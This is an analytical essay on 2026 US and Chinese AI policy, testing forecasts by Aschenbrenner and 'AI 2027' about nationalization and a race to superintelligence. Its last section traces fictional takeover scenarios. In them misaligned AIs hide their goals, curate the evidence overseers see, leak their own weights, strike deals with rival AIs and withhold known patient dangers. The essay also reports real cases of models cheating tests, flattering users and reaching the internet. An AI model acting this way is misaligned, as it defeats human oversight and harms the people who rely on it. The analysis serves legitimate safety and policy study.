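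A small stake could make the government a worse regulator. If the Treasury held $42 billion of OpenAI's shares, it would lose money by delaying one of the company's models and might gain some by delaying a competitor's. These incentives add to Adam Thierer's worry that officials who co-own labs will play favorites.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a half stake in AI labs. Half the voting shares would let the government choose directors and, through them, the chief executive. Some people on the left, including the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman, call for nationalization. They see the labs as too powerful or too valuable to leave to shareholders. Aschenbrenner also worries about the labs' power, but he wants a government project largely so that America can beat China.

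Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 discussion draft of a national AI law also mentions "potential nationalization". The phrase comes from an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Under that bill, the Energy Department would develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Studying nationalization is far short of planning to take over a lab, and the senators list it as a way to stop or contain superintelligence, which is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's reason.

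### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the program that sounds most like The Project. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order put the Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, in charge of connecting the government's supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work.

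The department had to pick at least 20 hard problems in fields such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology, and to show within 270 days that the platform could help with at least one. That December it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The Genesis Mission is a program for using AI in science, not a government AGI project. It leaves the AI labs separate and privately owned, and the order creating it came with no new money from Congress, let alone the trillions of dollars in Aschenbrenner's forecast. The government gets the most capable general models from the labs as a customer or partner. The program's platform could become part of a government AGI project, which would need computers, data and scientists with security clearances. But the national laboratories had most of those before the Genesis Mission, and the government would still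 lack the few hundred researchers who know how to build the best models.

### Who can slow a lab down

None of these measures lets an official tell a lab to train its next model more slowly. The labs themselves made the decisions to slow down in 2026, and some of their employees have been asking the government to get involved.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. They wanted governments to have a way to slow down together, a more modest request than an immediate halt. The letter is hard to reconcile with a simple race, in which a lab's own staff would be the least likely to want a way to slow down.

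OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In a November account of its safety measures, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said its most advanced training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

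These pauses are evidence that a leading lab can stop for safety without anyone forcing it to, but weak evidence that it would stop for long. OpenAI could expect to stay among the leaders after pausing for eleven days, and engineers could fix the problem by changing how they ran their computers. OpenBrain's committee faces a much harder choice in *AI 2027*, where the evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous and a safer design takes months.

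In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block dangerous training runs. He opposes a general pause but suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

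In *AI 2027*, a wait like this would have covered all or most of the two months between the vote on Agent-4 and people's last chance to keep control, giving the safety team time to look for better evidence. But it would also have used up OpenBrain's whole lead over DeepCent. In the real world, it would use up roughly the whole American lead if Graylin's estimate of two to three months is right. The letter's call for an international effort is therefore very important, because if China waited too, the United States could wait without losing its lead.

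David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. A new company might well find it harder than Anthropic to pay for audits and wait three months. The companies also disagree about which rules they want. According to 高, Anthropic supports compulsory tests and a government power to block models, while OpenAI's priority is one national standard instead of differing state laws. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models and defend open weights.

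*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that were in Congress by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
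| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | A lab needs approval for each advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Speed of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to giving Washington control over the pace of AI development. Evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally, so they could examine something like Agent-4 before it started doing research. The government could also limit growth in a lab's capabilities or in the resources that go into a new model, and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

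None of the three is law, and none is likely to become law soon. Eleven AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. The revised FRONTIER Act has none, although the original version had three (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

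Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures might come too late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Trump signed the act in June 2027, those measures would take effect in December 2028. By then, on Aschenbrenner's timetable, AI might already be doing the research that produces better AI.

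### A brake as well as an engine

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* mostly expect governments to take charge of AI to win a race. Much of the American pressure for state control in 2026 has instead aimed to slow or restrict AI. The employees who signed the letter want help to slow down, Amodei wants officials to be able to block a training run, and the sponsors of the three bills want to keep dangerous models from being used. Aschenbrenner does hope that a government project will use part of its lead for safety, and in *AI 2027* signs of misalignment are one reason officials tighten their control. But neither forecast gives much weight to public demand for the state to restrain AI.

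Officials' actions have been more mixed than the demands made of them. Trump's order is partly about America's "global AI dominance", and his administration justified its approach to advanced models by citing the danger that soldiers or spies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse them. Rivalry with China therefore helped motivate the restriction on Fable 5, but the restriction worked against a race. It cut Anthropic off from its customers, and for more than two weeks it kept the company's foreign employees from using its best model. A government whose first priority was to reach superintelligence before China would have had good reason to exempt those employees.

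It matters which aim wins because the same powers can serve both. An official who can halt every lab's training can also halt all but one, as the president does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Evaluators inside a lab could warn the public about a misaligned model, or report only to a president who wants to keep using it. Supporters of the bills are right that the government cannot stop a dangerous lab without the power to stop labs, but they cannot be sure that the next president will use that power as they would.

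### Was Aschenbrenner right about 2026?

Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that officials would start asking whether the US needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He was right about the mood. On June 30, 2026, the director of the CIA compared the most capable AI models to nuclear weapons, much as Aschenbrenner had expected officials to. By September, Solender (2026) was describing an "AI panic" in Congress in the Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

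He also had a fairly good idea of what would frighten people, and his examples included an AI that hacks critical systems by itself. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, though not into the power grids or banks he probably had in mind.

In 2026, officials were mostly asking who should test a model, who may use it and when a lab has to stop. The proposed answers were reviews, auditors and licenses. The clearest call for an AGI Manhattan Project came from the congressional commission in November 2024, earlier than Aschenbrenner expected, but it did not become policy. Trump invoked the Manhattan Project a year later, but for a science program.

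The forecast is therefore about half right so far, and its deadline is more than a year away. Aschenbrenner expected officials to resist the idea until a shock changed their minds. Several of the shocks he described happened in 2026, and Washington reacted by looking for ways to check the labs. That is some evidence against his view that fear of AI leads naturally to a government project to build it. Stronger evidence that China was sprinting toward superintelligence might still produce the reaction he expects.

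## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Many Americans argue that the United States can't slow AI down unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears confident claims about China from people in the AI industry who have just admitted they aren't China experts. The argument also leaves out the possibility that China could refuse to slow down because it wants better factories and hospitals, without trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

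Five signs would suggest that a country was racing to superintelligence. Its leaders would say it was their goal. The government or the biggest investors would gather chips into a few huge clusters. Labs would stop publishing their methods, and officials would merge the labs or direct their research. Finally, someone would spend money that made sense only if superintelligence were near. Spending is the most useful sign, because leaders can state a goal without pursuing it and governments keep secrets for many reasons. By these tests, several American companies are racing, while the US government is doing rather little of it.

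### What Chinese leaders say they want

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in detail in August 2025. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% use in six areas, including science, industry and government, by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, and none concerns how capable the best model is. A panel summary, Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, describes large-scale adoption as the main difference between China's path and those of Europe and the United States.

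The five-year plan for 2026–2030 has similar priorities. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It discussed AI separately, mainly as something to spread through the economy. The party thus used its most urgent language largely for technologies that foreigners can cut off. According to The Cairo Review, the plan also covers government purchases of computing power, the evaluation of models and the management of AI's risks. All of this could support a superintelligence project, but it would be just as useful for deploying AI widely, for example in hospitals.

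Translation has caused some confusion about China's goals. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, stressed the development of what many people translated as "artificial general intelligence". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic about whether China is racing to AGI, points out that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A couple of months after the meeting, an article in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained it in that weaker sense, as AI that can do many tasks. Later, an industry ministry program that also covered the metaverse funded "AGI" projects with datacenters of just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

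Some heads of China's labs are more ambitious. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said, "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that AGI was the company's ultimate goal, then changed that goal to superintelligence in September. Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful, saying that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

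In January 2026, several of these labs sent leaders to AGI-Next, a Beijing summit covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, wanted the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and treat small and large firms more equally, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. These are ordinary business requests, much more modest than asking for a Manhattan Project.

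### Money and chips

Harris and Harris cited a trillion-yuan program as a possible first move toward a national superintelligence strategy. The Bank of China launched the five-year program in January 2025 and will spread the money, about $28 billion a year, over chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners intended to spend about $100 billion a year on a single datacenter project, Stargate. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that Chinese state banks prefer safe, mature technologies, so they are unlikely to back a gamble on superintelligence. The Believer's best reply is that the bank's chairman named computing centers as a priority and called large models a pillar of national security.

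In early 2025 the private company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google together invested in 2024. The gap has probably not closed since. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, 2026) that American datacenter spending might reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

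President Xi Jinping has even worried that China is investing in too many AI projects. In July 2025 he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A leader racing to superintelligence might also object to a small project in every province, but he would probably then build one large project instead.

China has enough chips to build a much larger cluster than any it is known to have. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that China had about 15% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, compared with about 75% for the United States. The estimate is rough because Epoch could identify only a small share of the world's systems. ChinaTalk reports that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for ten clusters of 100,000, but companies and local governments scattered them across small datacenters,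 many of which were underused. Many of the chips were also weaker than the best American ones and of different designs, which would have made them hard to combine, but export controls can't fully explain why nobody tried.

Beijing has also turned down chips it could have bought. After the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made companies ask for approval to buy them. Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold none to China as of spring 2026. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was still a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

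This is the best evidence that China is not sprinting to superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence in two years and thought the winner would dominate the world would buy every chip it could get. China's leaders may instead be preparing for a contest that lasts decades, in which independence from American suppliers matters more than a few years of slower progress. That would still be a serious rivalry, but a very different one from the short, all-out race that Aschenbrenner fears.

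### Open models, passports and the army

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, along with detailed papers on how they made them. Countries do not usually share the results of a secret weapons program with their rivals. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, says Chinese researchers are less interested than American ones in AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion, and more interested in practical uses.

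But openness is mostly a business decision. Graylin explains that Alibaba releases models to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek to attract researchers and MiniMax to attract developers. ByteDance keeps its popular Doubao model closed, and Alibaba has been debating whether to protect its revenue by releasing less. So the open releases are stronger evidence about what companies want than about the aims of the state, which has so far seen no reason to stop them.

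China has been more protective of its researchers. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Holding passports is not specific to AI, since China has also collected those of many schoolteachers. The measures are consistent with a race, but also with an ordinary fear of spying and poaching.

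The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, is buying AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were the most prominent suppliers, though many younger private firms also won contracts. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

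Observers disagree about how much China's leading labs work with the military. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review in 2025 that the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and the magazine still saw no evidence of deep involvement a year later. The US government, however, blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernize China's military. Zhipu denied this. An American official later told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military. Neither accusation came with much public evidence.

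The PLA may not need the labs' help. Anyone can download an open model, so a Chinese officer can use DeepSeek's without a contract, and DeepSeek can't attach conditions like the ones Anthropic wanted. China's military could therefore come to depend on AI without the state taking control of any lab. But using freely available models to plan logistics or fly drones doesn't mean that the military is trying to build superintelligence.

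### Why Beijing steers

The Cairo Review describes China's approach as "state steering". Besides the compulsory review of new models, officials can influence a lab through the party's channels inside companies, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, government purchases and access to state computing centers. These tools give officials less need to own the lab. Officials have also used them to slow companies down. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, but had to wait months for new rules and a license before releasing it to the public.

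A government that takes over a lab could also drive away its researchers and customers, in China as in the United States. Chinese policy documents accordingly discuss researchers' pay, their movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law promises private businesses stronger rights, and The Wire China interprets it as a sign of looser state control.

DeepSeek's history is another argument for restraint. Graylin says neither government knew much about what the company had achieved until it became famous in January 2025. If Beijing had merged the country's AI research in 2024, it would probably have put a better-known company in charge.

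The Cairo Review suggests several conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures:

- One lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance.
- An AI model causes a serious accident or political unrest.
- War over Taiwan, or new sanctions, threatens China's access to computing power.
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with other priorities.
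- Chinese labs move their computing abroad, or take foreign money, in ways officials can't accept.

Even then, officials would probably start with tighter licenses, compulsory access to models and direct instructions to managers. A lab could end up doing whatever the state wanted while keeping its owners and its name, so formal nationalization is a poor test of state control in China. A better test is whether officials choose what the labs train. There is little public evidence that they do, beyond some pressure to make models run on Chinese chips.

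### The case for a hidden or emerging race

Much of the evidence against a race dates from 2025, and Chinese labs have changed since. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops better AI. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. That distinction may not last, because a lab that automates AI research could reach superintelligence soon afterward, even if Beijing never made it a goal.

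A second argument is that China has always been racing, without calling it a race. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told Hass that American politicians mostly use the race to justify policies after the fact, whereas in China it is "more baked into the dynamic". But Edelman also thinks the Chinese are pursuing applications while American labs pursue AGI, so his point supports a general technological race more than a race to superintelligence.

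William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown argue that China is also pursuing AGI by other routes, such as AI modeled on the brain and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. If they are right, people who look only for giant computing clusters could miss the most important work. But these approaches have a long record of disappointing results, and nobody has shown that they are close to producing AGI.

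China can keep a large project secret. In December 2025, Reuters described a government effort to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. Engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen worked under false names, and they had finished a prototype months before the outside world learned of it. People involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. Its secrecy is a reason to be less confident that China has no secret AGI program. But Beijing went to that trouble for chips, and a giant datacenter would be harder to hide than one machine.

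Better chips would eventually make a sprint easier. Aschenbrenner was predicting how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would react once it understood superintelligence, and he never claimed that the sprint had started. *Situational Awareness*, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, says that things could look very different "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI".

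On November 16, 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language about such risks in so authoritative a publication. The warning may reflect only the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion might want to start one before the Americans do. But they might also be more afraid of losing control, which makes restraint more attractive in a trust dilemma.

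ChinaTalk judged in 2025 that the Skeptic had won, especially on government policy. Rendall and colleagues reached much the same view in October 2026, though they cautioned that they could judge only China's public behavior. The skeptical view is still the better one. Several Chinese companies want AGI, and a few may be racing for it, but the state wants to spread the use of AI and stop depending on American chips. The evidence about companies is changing quickly, however, and a forecast that assumes Beijing will keep these priorities through 2028 would be nearly as speculative as one that assumes it will race to superintelligence.

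### What American controls and American talk changed

China wanted its own chips and a leading AI industry well before American officials talked about AGI. Its first big semiconductor fund dates from 2014 and its national AI plan from 2017. American policy can't have caused these ambitions, but it has made them more urgent. After the American export controls of October 2022, China put another $47 billion into its chip fund, pressed labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips and, in 2025, restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

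Chan says the controls slow Chinese labs by limiting their computing power. Graylin agrees that they hurt at first but thinks they have since sped up the development of Chinese chips, which are still one or two generations behind. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the labs' interest in other kinds of progress partly to the controls and partly to Beijing's own priorities. So the controls probably make a Chinese sprint less likely in the next few years and easier in the 2030s.

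Chinese policies that changed because of American talk alone are much harder to find. The clearest candidate dates from July 2025, just after Washington decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that America was not selling China its best chips, or even its third best, and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese leaders found these remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

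The United States had just loosened its policy, so a new restriction can't explain Beijing's reaction. Chinese officials also had other motives, including a fear of hidden tracking devices and a wish to help Huawei sell its own chips. But if the remarks mattered, they led China to accept less computing power. People who warn that talk will start a race expect it to make Beijing hurry, but here it seems to have slowed Beijing down, at least for a while.

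Chinese complaints also tend to be about what Washington has done. The introduction to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an August interview with a Fudan University scholar on the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, lists the blacklisting of Huawei, Biden's technology controls and a reported plan to ban Chinese models, but no speeches about superintelligence.

Talk may matter more for how Chinese experts interpret American actions. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that the US government will put national security ahead of a lab's values. When the heads of American labs compare AI to nuclear weapons, people in Beijing who already think the labs work closely with the government can read the comparison as official intent. That would give supporters of a Chinese sprint a better argument, though there is no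 public sign so far that they have prevailed.

### Three summits and an unwritten promise

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The Cairo Review says the idea was under discussion mainly because of Claude Mythos.

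In September, after American lab leaders called for a slowdown, China dismissed what it considered "fearmongering" (The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). The same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). China's leaders have some concern about AI takeover, since officials have been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). But a country that is behind has an obvious reason to reject a slowdown, because a slowdown could leave it behind permanently.

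The same month, after the second summit, the US government announced an AI dialogue and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, according to Axios. Such a channel would not limit what either side builds, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test and Beijing took it for an attack.

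The third meeting was in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", without explaining what they were. According to China's short official account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Trump also used the trip to oppose global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

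Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview, and he described it in two ways. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Moments later he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The first version would require human involvement in every target an AI selects, while the second would let an AI choose thousands of targets once a person had approved the operation.

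Nobody can settle which version the presidents meant, because the promise appears in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise would work. Xi and President Biden did better in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons and the White House published the commitment. An unwritten promise still suggests that both leaders want to appear cautious, but it gives neither of them a way to show that the other has broken it.

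China's official statements need similar care. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, collected encouraging ones in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July. In February the state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with the scientist Zeng Yi, under the motto "better slow than sorry". These statements show that Chinese experts can argue for caution in public, but they do not commit the government to it, as Beijing's response in September made clear.

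### China in *AI 2027* and in 2026

*AI 2027* has China begin nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026, so this part of the forecast can already be checked.

| | *AI 2027*, from mid-2026 | China by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | The state merges research around DeepCent | Dozens of labs compete |
| Computing power | Almost half goes to the merged project | Spread among many companies and local governments |
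| New chips | More than 80% go to one protected zone | No known zone of this kind |
| Foreign chips | China smuggles banned ones and buys older ones | Smugglers still bring some in, but Beijing discourages legal purchases |
| Distance behind the US | About six months | Two to three months, by Graylin's estimate in spring 2026 |

The scenario has been wrong about the merger. At the end of November, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasted America's three leading labs with a changing group of dozens in China. Zhipu and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January, which would be odd for the government to allow if it were about to nationalize them.

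A secret merger as large as the one in *AI 2027* is unlikely because it would be hard to hide. If one site took 80% of the country's new chips, Alibaba, ByteDance and their customers would soon run short. Well-known researchers would also disappear from their companies. A smaller secret program could escape notice, but it would not have the computing power that makes DeepCent dangerous in the story.

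*AI 2027* was more accurate about the Chinese leader's preference for manufacturing, which fits AI Plus well. In the story, he changes his mind because he fears falling too far behind. Xi had a similar reason for alarm in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The announcement nearly met one of The Cairo Review's conditions for tougher measures, which was that an American lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China relies on private companies. The publicly visible response was an agreement to talk.

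That is only one test, and a much harder one would come if an American lab fully automated its research. If Beijing did change course, signs would probably appear at the labs before any official announced it. Companies that now publish their best models would stop, their researchers would stop attending conferences abroad, and chips meant for Alibaba's customers would go elsewhere.

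## Whether the takeover story depends on state control and a race

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned before OpenBrain has an Oversight Committee and before any general relies on Agent-4's successor. The misalignment comes from training, which mostly rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks. A small part of the training aims at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, an answer that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one. A private lab with no foreign rival could make the same mistake. And if this kind of training produced AI that shared its makers' goals, even an intense race between two governments would not cause an AI takeover, though it might cause a war.

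State control and a race can still affect how hard people look for misalignment, whether they stop when they find signs of it, and how much power the AI gets.

### Which steps need a government or a rival

The table lists the main steps of the race ending. A step "needs" something if the step would be hard to explain without it, and deciding this is a matter of judgment.

| Step | Needs state control? | Needs a race with China? | Could commercial rivalry do the same work? |
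|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 becomes misaligned | No | No | It could add to the haste |
| OpenBrain keeps its best models secret | No | No | Partly: labs want to hide models but also to sell them |
| Clearances remove safety-minded staff | Yes | Mostly, since spies are the reason for them | Partly: managers can sideline critics themselves |
| The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | No | Yes, in the story | Yes, if another American lab is close behind |
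| The president refuses a pause | No | Yes | Only by lobbying him |
| The military deploys Agent-5 | No, but it needs a willing military customer | Yes, or another frightening enemy | No |
| Special economic zones build robots | No, but officials must waive rules | No, though it speeds them up | Mostly |
| Two AIs agree on a shared successor | No | No, but it needs a rival AI | Yes |

Secrecy begins as OpenBrain's own choice. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, citing the model's dangers, though it also wants to focus on using the model for research. It had promised to show Britain's AI institute its models before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British learn nothing. A few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do, so government involvement slightly reduces the secrecy at this stage.

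The clearances come directly from the Pentagon's contract, but they don't prevent the warning. OpenBrain still has a safety team in September, the team writes its memo about Agent-4, and someone leaks it. Fear of Chinese spies does more damage by giving OpenBrain one of its reasons to put Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity, so the AI that people most need to watch is guarding the computers it runs on.

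The vote matters most because the slowdown ending would follow if two members changed their minds. OpenBrain might well have made the same choice without any officials on the committee. In September, before the committee exists, OpenBrain's executives hear the case for pausing Agent-4 but hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's American competitors are too far behind to have this effect. Their new models in July are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January, so OpenBrain could pause for three months and still lead them. The argument for continuing would be much weaker without DeepCent, unless an American lab were one month behind.

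Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure already makes real labs less careful. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether a fast race is dangerous. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is sure that it is. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2023 companies had sometimes held a new model back for many months, but by 2025 outside tests took days or weeks.

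Brundage argues that if the labs had become better at testing, they would have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and popular coding systems cheated on their tasks. The stakes were low, and a lab might be more careful with something like Agent-4. But the labs made these mistakes without pressure from a government or from China.

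Only a government can refuse a treaty, but the president could have refused this one without controlling OpenBrain. Fear of losing doesn't explain his decision well either, because OpenBrain's leaders have just told him that America is ahead. He seems to want the decisive advantage for its own sake. By then Agent-5 is also choosing which evidence the committee sees, so the case for a pause is harder to make than it was in October.

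Military deployment requires generals who want the AI and an enemy they fear. It doesn't require much state control over the lab, since an army can buy a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. But the deployment happens in 2028, after people have probably lost their last chance to keep control. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly have staged a coup already, but it holds back because people might still manage to shut it down. It gains influence by giving good advice and trading favors. According to *AI 2027*, the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

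Weapons and robots make a takeover much less risky for Agent-5. Without them, it would have to wait longer, which would give people more time to discover its goals.

The special economic zones need officials who will waive the rules, but officials could do so out of greed as well as fear. China opened its first such zones around 1980 to attract foreign investors, and in the story Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into the American ones. The two AIs make the treaty to avoid fighting each other. Two companies' AIs could make the same deal, and an AI without a rival would not need one.

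The takeover story therefore depends much more on a close rival than on state control, and the rival does not have to be Chinese. If neither government raced or took control, AI could still gain power through companies and by advising politicians, though probably more slowly. The military part of the story would be the hardest to keep.

### Scenarios with other assumptions

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 story, where OpenBrain has two close American competitors, the competition does harm at first. The companies need money for datacenters, so they rush their AIs to market. One of them, NeuroMorph, sells a model that speeds up a hospital's medication software by removing a safety check. Four patients die, and the company's records show that the model had identified the danger and not reported it.

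The deaths also alarm the public and Congress, which makes labs give the Energy Department their models' weights for testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain uses 3%. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the president orders Agent-4 and a competitor's AI to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the White House will not let an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" keep running, even at the risk of losing to China. The president has Agent-4 shut down and uses the DPA to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, a lab with a safer model. Elaris uses 20% of its computing power for alignment and control.

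Rivalry with China undoes much of this. Agent-4 has already used its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4. It later publishes its weights, and more than a dozen governments that distrust the United States start using it, and some use it to aim drones and missiles. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they bargain instead. People keep the Earth, but the two AIs get three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

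Competition between labs only partly explains this better outcome, because the story also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. The story's author acknowledges being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo thought the events were a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he often sees similar events in the team's exercises.

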